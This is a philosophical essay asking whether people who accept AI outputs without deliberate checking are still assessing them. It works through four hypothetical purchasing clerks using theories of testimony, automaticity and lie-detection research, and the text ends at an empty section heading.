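# Whether automatic reliance on AI outputs counts as critical assessment

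## The question and the terms it needs

Automatic reliance on AI outputs means using what an AI system produces as a basis for belief or action without deliberately checking it. People rely on AI in this way when they copy a chatbot's answer into an email or act on a summary of a document they have not read. Two bodies of research describe such behaviour in nearly opposite terms. One holds that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) calls these mechanisms epistemic vigilance. If they work without effort or awareness, someone who accepts an answer without thinking may still have checked it. The other body of research, on automation, describes complacency (checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for) and automation bias (following an automated cue, or its silence, against available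 contrary evidence). Whether unthinking acceptance can be critical assessment depends partly on evidence about minds and machines, and partly on what one means by "automatic", "assessment" and "the person".

Four invented clerks in a purchasing office illustrate the possibilities. An AI tool summarises each supplier contract, and a clerk either enters the summary in the firm's records or opens the contract itself. The credulous clerk enters every summary, whatever it contains. The alert clerk also enters summaries without thinking about them, but she stops when something looks wrong, such as a cancellation fee larger than the value of the contract. The rule-following clerk gives no thought to individual summaries either. She once spent a month comparing summaries with contracts and found the tool dependable on the firm's standard forms but poor on anything with handwritten amendments. She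 now enters summaries of standard forms unread and opens every other contract. The deliberating clerk thinks hard about every summary, but only about how confident the wording sounds.

Suppose that on Tuesday every contract is a standard form, the tool makes no mistakes and nothing looks odd. The credulous clerk, the alert clerk and the rule-following clerk enter the same summaries at the same speed. A supervisor with a complete recording of the day could not tell them apart, because they differ in how they would have handled summaries unlike these, and there were none that day. The deliberating clerk stands out because he is slower, so a supervisor who judged assessment by time spent would credit only him, even though his effort may be useless.

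The same difficulty arises with real usage data. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, looked for eleven observable behaviours in 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026. In the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an app, users gave more direction and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1). Perhaps finished-looking work discourages questions, or perhaps these tasks require less factual precision. Anthropic also notes that users may run the code, show the draft to a colleague or silently compare a claim with what they know, none of which would appear in the conversation. The figures therefore measure only visible checking, and cannot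 show how many of the users who didn't visibly check resemble the credulous clerk and how many the alert one.

In this report, reliance means using an AI output as a basis for belief or action. Acceptance means taking an output as true, or as good enough to use, with or without thought. Reliance and acceptance usually occur together, but a clerk can rely on a summary without accepting it if she uses it only to find a clause that she then reads in full. Assessment is any process that makes acceptance depend on signs of whether the source or the content is sound. The word "critical" adds little to this definition, because acceptance depends on those signs only if the process can end in refusal.

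This definition leaves open whether the process must be conscious, because that is the point in dispute. It excludes the credulous clerk, who would have done the same thing whatever a summary contained, though all his entries may be true if the tool is good enough. The rule-following clerk seems to qualify, because her acceptance depends on the type of contract, which she found to be a sign of accuracy when she checked some time ago. The deliberating clerk also qualifies, provided that "signs" covers whatever a person treats as a sign. Otherwise no bad assessment would count as an assessment, and it would be hard to say what he is doing wrong.

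That leaves the alert clerk, who is the hard case. Something in her responds to oddities in the summaries, but she did not start it and could not describe how it works. Is she assessing the summaries, or is this only something that happens in her?

### The person and the process

Philosophers of mind use the terms "personal" and "sub-personal" to distinguish what a person does from what a part of the person does. Saying that a visitor recognised a famous painting ascribes the recognition to the person, while saying that the fusiform gyrus, a region of the brain, recognises faces ascribes it to a part. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, traces the terms to Daniel Dennett's 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, which compared everyday accounts of what people can do with scientific accounts of brains and nervous systems. In this report, a sub-personal process is one in a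 person's mind that the person does not direct and usually cannot report.

Even if the alert clerk's check is sub-personal, she may still be assessing the text herself. "She noticed that the fee was absurd" and "a comparison of the text with stored knowledge produced a mismatch" can both be true of one event. Drayson points out that personal and sub-personal explanations can pick out the same thing in two different ways. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) argues that the distinction applies to representations, such as descriptions, and not to the things in the world that they represent.

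Drayson gives reasons to doubt that the alert clerk must be consciously aware of the check for it to count as hers. People believe that oranges are not green without ever having considered the matter, and most English speakers put adjectives in the right order ("cute old purple house") without knowing that they do. An alternative test is integration, by which a capacity belongs to a person when it shapes her behaviour in the right way. Someone who gathers the green fruit and leaves the oranges behind shows that she believes oranges are not green. By this test, the clerk's check is hers if it regularly stops her from entering bad summaries. It remains open how much integration is needed and whether reflexes qualify. The choice of test also affects whether a sincere anti-racist who sorts images along stereotyped lines has a racist attitude. He does on a loose integration test, but not if an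 attitude must be open to introspection and endorsement before it counts as his.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "person". Some philosophers mean a rational, reflective agent who can answer for what she does. Most cognitive scientists mean any individual, including a rat, to which they will attribute personality traits. The alert clerk's check seems to be something she does if a person is just an individual, but something that happens to her if a person must be a reflective agent. Others, including John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, deny that science can fully capture explanations by reasons in terms of mechanisms. On their view, a complete account of how the clerk's check works would not settle whether she stopped for a reason.

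Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, reflective kind. On the standard version, as Drayson explains, both kinds are sub-personal explanations of things that persons do, so the clerk's slow deliberation also depends on sub-personal processes. The standard version therefore doesn't separate what the person does from what those processes do, although some theorists have proposed assigning slow thinking to the person and fast thinking to the processes.

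### Senses of "automatic"

Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, divided automaticity into four features (awareness, intention, efficiency and control) and held that complex social behaviour typically combines them in varying ways. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, reviews the later evidence and defines the terms. A process is unintended if it does not result from a goal to engage in it. It is uncontrolled in the "counteracting" sense if a goal to prevent, change or interrupt it has no effect. It is efficient, or effortless, if it needs little attention, and fast if it needs little time. It is unconscious if the person is unaware of its input, its output or the transition from one to the other.

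The alert clerk is aware of the summary and notices when something is off, but she is not aware of the step between the two. Her check is therefore unconscious in Moors's sense, although she can act on its result.

Some theorists have thought that these features always occur together, for example because attention is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and consciousness is necessary for control. An effortless process would then also be unconscious and uncontrolled. Moors finds that the evidence is against such a close link, and advises writers to specify which feature they mean when they call a process automatic. The rule-following clerk's acceptance, for example, is automatic in two senses, because it is fast and takes almost no attention, but not in three others, because she knows what she is accepting, adopted the rule on purpose, and could drop it tomorrow.

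"Automatic" can also describe either accepting an output or checking it. The credulous clerk accepts outputs automatically and doesn't check them, while the alert clerk does both automatically. A check that is hard to stop is useful because it protects someone who is tired or on the telephone, but acceptance that is hard to stop is harmful. An experiment showing that people accept AI outputs automatically would not by itself show whether they also check them automatically.

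### Assessment, good assessment and responsibility

People often confuse three questions about a case like this: whether what goes on is assessment, whether it is good assessment, and whether the person is responsible for it. The deliberating clerk does assess, but badly. To describe what goes wrong, *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) distinguishes an automatic check on incoming claims, the disposition to heed what the check turns up, and calibration, which sets how much scrutiny follows. Calibration involves two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells sound outputs from unsound ones, and the criterion is how readily the judge accepts outputs of either kind. A clerk who knows little contract law has low sensitivity, while one who opens the contract at every misplaced comma has a strict criterion. Relaxing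 that criterion would not improve her sensitivity.

Kubsch grades people on how they use the evidence they have. He counts a reader as uncalibrated if she trusts an answer because it sounded confident, even when the answer is right. A reader who trusts a claim that her knowledge gives her no reason to doubt is calibrated, even when the claim is wrong. One can also grade assessment by its results, and the two grades can differ. If the tool happened to word its better summaries more confidently, the deliberating clerk would score well on results, but he would still score badly by Kubsch's standard unless he had found out about that connection.

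Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, gives a simple model of results. Let *a* be the probability that a statement from an AI is true, and *b* the probability that the user's filter handles a statement correctly, so that she believes it if it is true and ignores it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement she believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

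With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time and a filter that is right 90 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.54/0.58, or about 93 per cent. A decent filter can thus make up for a mediocre source. The 90 per cent is an assumption. With the same AI, the credulous clerk, who has no filter, ends up with 60 per cent true beliefs. A filter that is right 55 per cent of the time raises the figure to about 65 per cent, and using it still counts as assessment, though poor. If confident wording has no connection with accuracy, the deliberating clerk also ends up at 60 per cent, despite spending much more time. If confident wording is associated with error, he does worse. The model gives the filter the same accuracy on true and false statements, so it cannot represent a clerk who is merely lenient.

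Responsibility is a further question. The credulous clerk assesses nothing, but his employer can still blame him for a false entry because checking was his job. The alert clerk may assess well through a mechanism she never chose. On the demanding notion of a person, she may deserve no credit for its successes, though she could be at fault for relying on it for a very large contract. The rule-following clerk at least has a rule she can be asked about, and she can defend or change it. "She didn't even think about it" can express a complaint of any of these kinds. Evidence that she spent two seconds on each summary is relevant to all of them but isn't enough to settle any.

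### Speakers and instruments

How much checking a clerk should do depends on what kind of source the tool is. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call what people tell one another testimony, and have long argued over what entitles a hearer to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions. Reductionists say a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons may not ultimately rest on more testimony. Their main worry is that without this requirement, gullible people could justifiably believe a random blogger just because they had no grounds to doubt him. Non-reductionists answer that people have a presumptive right to believe what others tell them. This right lapses when there is a defeater, which is a reason that removes or weakens one's entitlement to accept a claim.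 They argue that if hearers needed more than this, small children could not justifiably believe their parents, and travellers could not justifiably believe a stranger's directions. Some non-reductionists add that the hearer must be counterfactually sensitive to defeaters, meaning that she would have noticed and responded to one if it had existed.

If a presumptive right needs only the absence of defeaters, even the credulous clerk has a right to believe everything he enters on the error-free Tuesday. Under the added condition he loses that right, while the alert clerk keeps hers if her check is good enough. The rule-following clerk can also satisfy the reductionists, because her reasons come from her own comparison of summaries with contracts.

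But all of this concerns speakers, and no one claims a presumptive right to trust a thermometer. Iizuka takes the usual conditions for relying on instruments from Ernest Sosa. The instrument must in fact be reliable, and the user needs a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a record of good results. Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, argues that when a hearer believes a speaker, the process to evaluate extends to the speaker, whereas when someone reads a clock, it does not extend to the clock. Goldberg (2024), in *Testimonial reliance*, adds that reliance on a speaker's say-so has features relevant to justification that most mainstream theories cannot represent, because they are limited to the hearer.

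An AI summary has the form of testimony, but a machine produces it. Philosophers who require a testifier to have beliefs, intentions or responsibility usually conclude that a machine cannot be one. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) still holds generative AI to the standards for good testimony, which are competence and responsiveness to the audience's needs. Its reason is that users may treat fluent outputs much as they treat testimony, and it does not ascribe beliefs, intentions or moral agency to the model.

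Iizuka focuses on the user rather than the machine. He proposes that a person regards a source as a testifier when she takes its output at face value, and as an instrument when she works out something else from it. For example, he keeps his house clock ten minutes fast, so when it reads 1:55 he knows that it is about 1:45. He can learn the time from a reading that is false at face value because the clock is stable, meaning that its output keeps a constant relation to the time. A user can treat a chatbot either way. When asked to translate philosophy into Japanese, ChatGPT often rendered "defeat", a technical term in epistemology, with words for losing or for losing a lawsuit, and a user who has learned this pattern can substitute the correct term.

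By that standard, the credulous, alert and rule-following clerks all regard the tool as a testifier, but the rule-following clerk does so on the kind of grounds people have for trusting instruments. If she discovered that the tool always turned business days into calendar days, and corrected for it, she would be using it as an instrument outright. But how a user regards a tool does not determine whether her filter for falsehood suits it. Iizuka allows that AI systems may not signal falsehood the way people do, and that users who unconsciously perceive a program as human may apply the wrong filter. The alert clerk is the most exposed to this error because she relies only on her sense that something looks wrong.

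## Whether assessment has to be conscious

There is a short argument that the alert clerk assesses the summaries she enters. Assessing a source means being disposed to register signs that it is untrustworthy and to respond to them. This disposition can operate without the person's awareness, so someone who has it is assessing what she accepts even when nothing comes to mind. Most of the disagreement is about the argument's definition of assessing. Some philosophers think that a person assesses critically only if she weighs reasons she could state. Others think that a hearer may accept what people tell her without assessing it at all, and for them it matters less whether the alert clerk assesses the summaries.

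### Monitoring without awareness

The classic version of the argument in the philosophy of testimony comes from Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994), which argues against a presumptive right to trust any speaker. Fricker thinks competent users of a language know too much to rely on such a right. They know that people lie and make honest mistakes, and that false statements are quite common on some subjects. When a good many statements are false, it is irrational to conclude that the next one is true merely because someone has made it. She concludes that a hearer should always assess whether a speaker is trustworthy, and that anyone who believes without doing so is gullible.

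This is less demanding than it seems. The hearer has to judge only whether the speaker is sincere in making this particular remark, and competent enough on the matter that the remark would be true if sincere. Fricker says explicitly that she doesn't mean the kind of vetting a security service does. The hearer draws on whatever relevant things she already knows, and she monitors the speaker, which for Fricker means that if there were signs of untrustworthiness at any point in the conversation, she would register them and respond appropriately.

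Fricker thinks that ordinary hearers usually do this to some extent, typically without being conscious of it. They can generally put their verdict into rough words, such as "I didn't like the look of him" or "she seemed perfectly normal". But the cues behind it often stay at what she calls an "irretrievably sub-personal level", where reflection can't recover them.

This creates a difficulty for Fricker, because she also holds that a person knows something only if she can defend her belief in it. Fricker says it would be demanding the impossible to make hearers list their cues. Instead, a hearer must be able to say that "she can tell" about that sort of thing, even though she does not know how she does it. The hearer thus monitors unconsciously and need not rehearse her defence, but she must be able to give it when someone challenges her.

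The alert clerk monitors in this sense if an absurd fee would stop her. Whether she could also defend herself is less clear. She would have to know that she can tell a bad summary from a good one, and feeling confident isn't enough, because a clerk who had never learned whether her hunches were right would be just as ready to say "I can tell."

Fricker also treats sincerity and competence differently. A hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless she notices a sign to the contrary. She may assume competence in the same way on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's relevant talents and circumstances. The terms of a supplier contract are hardly something people nearly always get right, and common sense about people gives no assurance that software will get them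 right. So by Fricker's standard, the alert clerk needs to know something about how well the tool handles contracts, even if she is good at spotting oddities.

One might object that being disposed to check something is different from checking it. A householder who would check her locks if a neighbour reported a burglary isn't checking them now. Similarly, a clerk who would stop entering summaries if the IT department warned her about the tool is responsive to one kind of sign, but no process in her mind is examining the summary on her screen. Fricker seems to have seen this, because she describes monitoring as the "actual engagement" of a sensitivity to signs. The short argument needs to require actual engagement too. It works for the alert clerk if some process compares each summary with what she knows and usually finds nothing wrong, but not for someone who is merely ready to start looking.

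Goldberg has a candidate for such a process. In a passage from his 2007 book *Anti-Individualism* that Grodniewicz quotes in *Effective filtering*, Goldberg sides with the non-reductionists who require counterfactual sensitivity to defeaters. The hearer must be alert to defeaters but need not search for them. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert 2025) explains how Goldberg thinks this might work. Processes the hearer is unaware of constantly test incoming statements for coherence with what she already believes. When they find a conflict, she may begin to reflect consciously, and may then reject the statement or revise her earlier belief.

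Goldberg supports this condition with the case of Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone and never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. In Herbert's retelling, Polyanna believes something a woman called Erika tells her. She has no good reason to doubt it, but she would have believed Erika even if there had been excellent reasons for doubt. Goldberg concludes that any adequate theory must count Polyanna's belief as unjustified. Nothing went wrong in this conversation, so the fault must lie in how she would have responded in others. The credulous clerk has the same fault. Unlike Fricker, Goldberg does not require the hearer to have positive reasons for trusting the speaker, so the alert clerk can meet his condition even if she can't say anything to defend her belief.

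The argument draws on psychology through *Epistemic Vigilance*, which claims that communication remains advantageous to humans, despite the risk of being misinformed, because they have "a suite of cognitive mechanisms for epistemic vigilance". In a passage that Herbert quotes, the paper suggests that some of these mechanisms may draw on abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation, including moral evaluation and watching for cheating. On this account, human minds are vigilant as a matter of course.

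The fact that people monitor what they are told does not show that they need to. Herbert compares monitoring to the odd faces people make when they open a tight jar, which often accompany the effort but aren't required for it. The philosopher Michaelian likewise separates the descriptive claim that receivers have a filter against dishonesty from Fricker's norm that they must monitor, although he notes how well the two fit together before disputing them. *Epistemic Vigilance* would not settle whether a hearer needs to monitor in order to know things from testimony. But its claim about mechanisms, if true, is directly relevant to whether people who accept things unthinkingly are in fact assessing them, because that is a descriptive question. How well the mechanisms perform is a separate question. Grodniewicz puts people's accuracy at detecting lies at about 54 per cent, and Graham, in *Deception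 detection research*, says that research has refuted the folk theory of lying on which Fricker relies.

### Reasons one can state

Many teachers would say that none of this is *critical* assessment. In *Educating Reason* (1988), an influential account of critical thinking, the philosopher of education Harvey Siegel describes a critical thinker as someone who is appropriately moved by reasons. Such a person is able to assess reasons, which includes understanding the principles that separate good ones from bad, and is habitually inclined to do so. Ernest Sosa, from whom Iizuka takes his conditions for relying on instruments, distinguishes two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable ability. Reflective knowledge also requires the person to understand how she came by the belief and why that way of forming beliefs deserves trust.

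One can draw on Siegel and Sosa to build a demanding view, on which critical assessment means weighing reasons that one can state. This goes somewhat beyond both philosophers, since Siegel's formula is about being moved by reasons and Sosa counts animal knowledge as knowledge. But it captures what people usually mean when they complain that somebody accepted an answer "uncritically", and it excludes the alert clerk.

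The view that assessment has to be conscious has trouble with the deliberating clerk. He consciously weighs a reason and can state it, namely that the summary is confidently worded. If that is enough for critical assessment, he is a critical assessor and the alert clerk, who would catch the absurd fee, is not. Siegel could reply that the deliberating clerk does not understand why confident wording is poor evidence of accuracy, so reasons do not move him appropriately. But this reply objects that his reasons are bad, and the alert clerk's are better. A cancellation fee larger than the value of the contract is a good reason to stop, and it moves her even though she hasn't formulated it.

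Experts who cannot say what they respond to raise the same problem. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The fire did not react as it should have, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. He worked out only later, while going over the incident with interviewers, that the room had been too hot and too quiet for the fire he thought he was fighting. It seems more natural to say that he assessed the fire in the house and learned afterwards how he had done it, although on the demanding view he did not critically assess it until the interview.

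A defender of the demanding view can reply that the lieutenant could have stated a reason at the time, namely that years of fighting fires had made such feelings worth taking seriously. This reply is fair, and it applies Fricker's "she can tell" to the lieutenant. But it works only if reasons about one's own track record count among the reasons one can state. The alert clerk could then qualify too, once she had a track record and knew about it.

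Stating one's reasons still has considerable advantages. Before the interview, the lieutenant could not have taught his cues to a recruit, and a colleague could not have told him that one of them was misleading. A clerk who doesn't know what standards she applies is in the same position. These are good reasons to want people to make their assessments explicit where they can, but they don't justify denying that an inexplicit assessment takes place.

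Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind and language, separates having reasons from reflecting on them more sharply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he thinks that some nonhuman animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs, although they cannot access or understand those reasons. If he is right, a reason can be one's own even if one cannot state it.

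### Acceptance by default

Burge's view of testimony makes the alert clerk's monitoring unnecessary. His Acceptance Principle, as Herbert quotes it from a 1993 paper, is that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented to her as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge reasons that when somebody presents something intelligible as true, the hearer may presume that its source is rational. She may rely on what others tell her much as she relies on her eyes or her memory, which she does not have to test before believing them.

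Burge distinguishes entitlement from justification. A justified belief rests on reasons, whereas a person can be entitled to a belief without understanding that entitlement or even having access to it. Children, for example, are entitled to believe what they see, though they couldn't explain why. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer never gains an entitlement because of something she does or recognises. So on Burge's view, unthinking acceptance can be proper, but that doesn't make it assessment. Someone who defends automatic reliance by appealing to his principle is arguing that the user had no need to assess the output, not that she assessed it.

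It is also uncertain whether the principle extends to software. A fluent summary is intelligible and reads as though somebody were presenting it as true, but the entitlement to believe it depends on a presumption that the source is rational. Burge argued that mathematicians can be entitled to believe the output of a computer proof without first establishing that computers are reliable, because the program carries out reasoning that they understand and could in principle do themselves. The clerks cannot follow how a language model gets from contract to summary, so they would need some other ground for presuming that the source is rational.

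Fricker calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Her criticism applies to any such right, and Herbert shows how it applies to Burge in particular. One compromise would keep the right but require hearers to be alert to defeaters. Fricker answers that a duty to be constantly alert to signs of untrustworthiness is a duty to assess. The hearer may still start from trust, but only as a default hypothesis within an assessment. By that reasoning, Goldberg's condition is closer to Fricker's requirement than to Burge's principle, even though Goldberg presents it as a form of non-reductionism.

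The charge of gullibility is only partly fair. Herbert reads Burge as saying that a reason defeats an entitlement when it is available to the person. Suppose that on Wednesday the tool reports a cancellation fee larger than the value of the contract. The credulous clerk has both figures in front of him and knows enough about business to see that the fee is absurd. This gives him a reason to doubt the report, so he loses his entitlement to believe it even though he ignores the reason. Burge's view therefore does not entitle him to believe everything. Burge and Fricker disagree about Tuesday's case, in which the clerk has no such reason and his only failing is that he would have ignored one.

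Traffic law contains both kinds of rule. Burge's principle resembles the rule against running red lights, and the monitoring requirement resembles the rule against careless driving. A driver who never looks at traffic lights is driving carelessly, even on a street where they are all green and he runs no red light. The first kind of rule may be enough to judge whether a particular belief is in order, but only the second is relevant to whether the person was assessing anything, because assessing depends on how she handles what she reads and not on whether this item happened to be sound.

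Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, doubts that people ever accept things on say-so alone. He argues that a hearer's memories, beliefs and summaries of past experience always supply additional evidence, whether she wants them to or not. If so, adults as credulous as Polyanna may be rare, and the credulous clerk is an idealisation. But this background could help to produce beliefs without being able to prevent them. A clerk's experience of good software might make him readier to accept every summary without ever causing him to reject one. He would then have evidence for his beliefs without assessing the summaries.

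### Trust and responsibility

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues that among people, unconscious monitoring has an advantage over deliberate checking, because deliberate checking destroys trust. Someone who asks a friend to look after her children and then installs security cameras does not trust the friend, whatever she says. But if people trusted indiscriminately, the unscrupulous would exploit them. Levy, citing Fricker, resolves this difficulty by treating vigilance as implicit. Mechanisms outside awareness monitor for signs of insincerity, ill will or incompetence, and explicit scrutiny begins only when they detect any.

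Levy concludes from this that the people fooled in one of his cases, a Twitter hoax, had behaved responsibly. The account appeared to belong to an anonymous anthropology professor at Arizona State University. In July 2020 a neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and it soon came out that the neuroscientist had invented her. A geneticist who had been taken in said afterwards that they should have known, since, for instance, the professor and the neuroscientist had sometimes answered questions addressed to each other. Levy disagrees, because the two were supposedly in a relationship, which would explain this, and the other warning signs also had innocent explanations.

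He also warns against trying to become a little more suspicious. Evidence about people's honesty is nearly always ambiguous, so someone who starts looking for deceit will find signs of it everywhere. Since most speakers are honest, she will probably reject more true statements than false ones. Scientists could not work that way, because they have time to verify only a tiny part of what they rely on. They check a colleague's methods or data only when something seems wrong.

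Part of this applies to the purchasing office. The clerks are also short of time, and a clerk who reads suspiciously might well reject many good summaries because of odd phrasing. The argument about trust applies less easily, because Levy separates trust from mere reliance by how one would feel if let down. A person feels betrayed when a friend fails her, but only disappointed when her car won't start. If the clerks rely on their tool as a driver relies on a car, they damage no relationship by opening the contracts to check it. Levy's reason for keeping vigilance implicit among colleagues is therefore a weak reason for keeping it implicit with software.

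The Twitter case also exposes a gap in the idea of counterfactual sensitivity. The professor's followers did not respond to signs that were there, at least in hindsight. Requiring a hearer to be able to respond to every sign that later turns out to have meant something would make the condition impossible to meet, while requiring her to respond only to the signs she would in fact notice would let everyone meet it, including Polyanna. So the condition needs an independent standard for which signs a hearer ought to notice, and that standard will presumably depend on what she knows and how much is at stake. Fricker says that people are less ready to accept a statement unchecked when it matters very much whether it is true. The alert clerk surely ought to notice an absurd fee, but a plausible fee that the tool copied from the wrong contract may well not be something she ought to notice, so she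 could miss it without being careless.

### What the views imply for the four clerks

If Burge's principle covers software at all, it gives all four clerks the same standing on the error-free Tuesday, whether they spent two seconds or ten minutes on a summary.

The other philosophers would all fault the credulous clerk on both Tuesday and Wednesday, even Levy, who recommends trust as the default attitude. Levy recommends it to people whose implicit vigilance is working and who belong to networks that filter out deception in other ways. The credulous clerk has no vigilance, and if nobody looks at his entries after him, he has no such network either.

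Fricker says that a person who tries to assess a speaker but does it badly is also being gulled, and the deliberating clerk fits this description. He fails Goldberg's condition because he would enter the absurd fee if the summary reported it in a confident tone. In Siegel's terms, he has the inclination to assess reasons but not the ability. He has the kind of perspective on his source that Sosa requires, but it is mistaken.

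The rule-following clerk does best by the demanding view. She can state her reason for accepting summaries of standard forms and explain how she came by it, and she has the specific knowledge of competence that Fricker asks for. But she does not meet Fricker's requirement that a hearer *always* monitor. She would miss an absurd fee in the summary of a standard form. Because she tested the tool only once, she would also miss a software update that made it worse on those forms. She is sensitive to handwritten amendments, and Goldberg would have to decide whether that is enough. Philosophers who write about cognitive integration, which means using a tool while being in a position to notice when it stops being reliable, would question her reliance on the tool after such an update.

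The alert clerk would notice the fee. She meets Goldberg's condition if her check works on each summary and catches what it should, and she follows Levy's recommendation if she opens the contract whenever something seems wrong to her. Sosa could credit her with animal knowledge, but a strict reader of Siegel would not call her assessment critical. Fricker would agree that she is assessing the summaries, but would add that she cannot yet defend her reliance on them, because she doesn't know how good the tool is or whether she can tell when it has gone wrong. She could find out both by comparing summaries with their contracts for a month, noting before each comparison whether the summary seemed odd.

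## Whether unconscious monitoring catches false statements

The alert clerk could test her sense for bad summaries by recording for a month how often it is right. Psychologists have studied similar abilities in people generally. Readers seem to compare a statement automatically with what they already know, though this catches only glaring errors. Listeners who judge from a speaker's words and manner whether she is lying do little better than guessing.

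### Checking the statement

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked whether understanding a statement and believing it are separate steps. Grodniewicz describes two models. In the Cartesian model, a reader first understands a statement and then accepts or rejects it. In the Spinozan model, she believes a statement as soon as she understands it, and rejecting it takes further time and effort. If she runs out of time or is distracted, she should end up with no belief either way on the Cartesian model, but on the Spinozan model she should end up believing what she read, even if it was false.

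Gilbert's participants, under time pressure or mental load, formed beliefs from statements that the experimenters had explicitly identified as false. Gilbert sided with Spinoza, writing that believing may be "more like involuntary comprehension than it is like rational assessment" (quoted in Michaelian 2012, *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*). If he was right about all statements, anyone who hears that Paris is in Germany briefly believes it.

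Later experiments suggest that belief is not quite so automatic. The psychologists Richter and Isberner study what they call validation, a check of incoming statements against what the reader knows and has just read. It responds to plain falsehoods ("Soft soap is edible"), to implausible sequences (a man with a broken leg calls the plumber) and to contradictions with earlier text (a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger). Kubsch reports that readers slow down at statements that contradict what they know, even when the task requires them to ignore the contradiction. They must therefore have registered the contradiction without trying to.

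This is good evidence for the kind of process that the argument about the alert clerk needs. If validation works on everything people read, some process in her is comparing each summary with what she knows, so she is doing more than being ready to check. That process should also pick up an inconsistency like a cancellation fee larger than the value of the contract.

But validation is a crude filter. Grodniewicz calls it "virtually helpless against plausible falsehoods", and how much seems plausible depends on how much the reader knows. Kubsch points out that a misconception can make the check pass false claims and flag true ones. He also notes that slower reading shows that the check has picked something up, but not that the reader acts on it. A clerk might hesitate for a fraction of a second over an odd clause and then enter the summary anyway. Her acceptance would not depend on the sign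 she had registered, so she would not have assessed the summary in the sense used here.

Grodniewicz combines these findings in a model with two streams. A fast stream processes only the content of each statement and adds it to the hearer's beliefs unless validation stops it. A slower stream tracks who said what and can factor in, for instance, that the speaker is a prolific liar. By then the hearer already believes the statement, unless it was obviously false, so the slower stream can at most make her reconsider. Grodniewicz concludes that filtering cannot reliably keep false beliefs from forming as people listen, however hard they try.

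That conclusion counts a belief as a failure even if it lasts only a moment. A clerk who believes an odd clause for half a second, and then checks the contract before entering anything, has not relied on a falsehood. Reliance depends less on whether doubt comes before belief than on whether it comes before action. The model does give reason to expect people to rely on falsehoods when they are rushed or distracted, because they lack the time and attention to reconsider.

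### Checking the speaker

Fricker's hearer also monitors the speaker. In a typical experiment on lie detection, as Herbert describes it, students watch short video clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say after each clip whether they heard a lie. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best group in any study averaged 73 per cent, and fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60.

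The judges also tended to call statements truthful, which psychologists call truth bias. They correctly classified about 61 per cent of truthful statements but only about 47 per cent of lies. Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing people's ability to detect lies altogether, because the effect, measured relative to how much judges differ from one another, is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. People's verdicts depend on whether the speaker is lying, but too weakly to protect them much from lies.

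One reason is that liars give few reliable signs, and people look for the wrong ones. Michaelian cites a study of 75 countries in which the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, but gaze is not a sign of lying. People also expect liars to fidget with their hands, though liars tend to move them less. Joseph Shieber, another philosopher who uses this research against Fricker, adds that police officers do not do significantly better than anyone else. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, as reported by Grodniewicz, explains the 54 per cent differently. In his view, a few people are transparent liars and we can only guess about the rest. Someone who knew a tenth of the answers on a true-or-false exam and guessed the others would similarly score 55 per cent on average.

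In these experiments, people judge whether someone is lying, and their unconscious monitoring might be more accurate than those judgments. Accusing someone of lying can have bad consequences, especially if the accusation is wrong, so people may have reason to hold back. According to ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), indirect measures suggest that the nonconscious mind may detect lies accurately. Bond and DePaulo left indirect measures out of their analysis, so their figures do not count against this idea. But if it is true, people register lies unconsciously and still call about half of them truthful. Fricker defines monitoring to include an appropriate response, so a signal that has no effect on what people accept is at best half of what she requires.

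Herbert separates strong monitoring, in which the hearer attends to the speaker's tone, gaze and fidgeting, from weak monitoring, in which she only looks for conflicts with what she already believes. He doubts that lie-detection experiments test weak monitoring at all. If he is right, the experiments are evidence against Fricker's account but not against Goldberg's, which relies on checks for coherence.

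A statement can also be false without being a lie. Levine (2014) counts a message as honest if the speaker has no deceptive purpose, even if it is false. Fricker's hearer must also watch for incompetence, but experiments on lying do not show how well people notice it, because a sincerely mistaken speaker has nothing to hide.

### Ella's two schools

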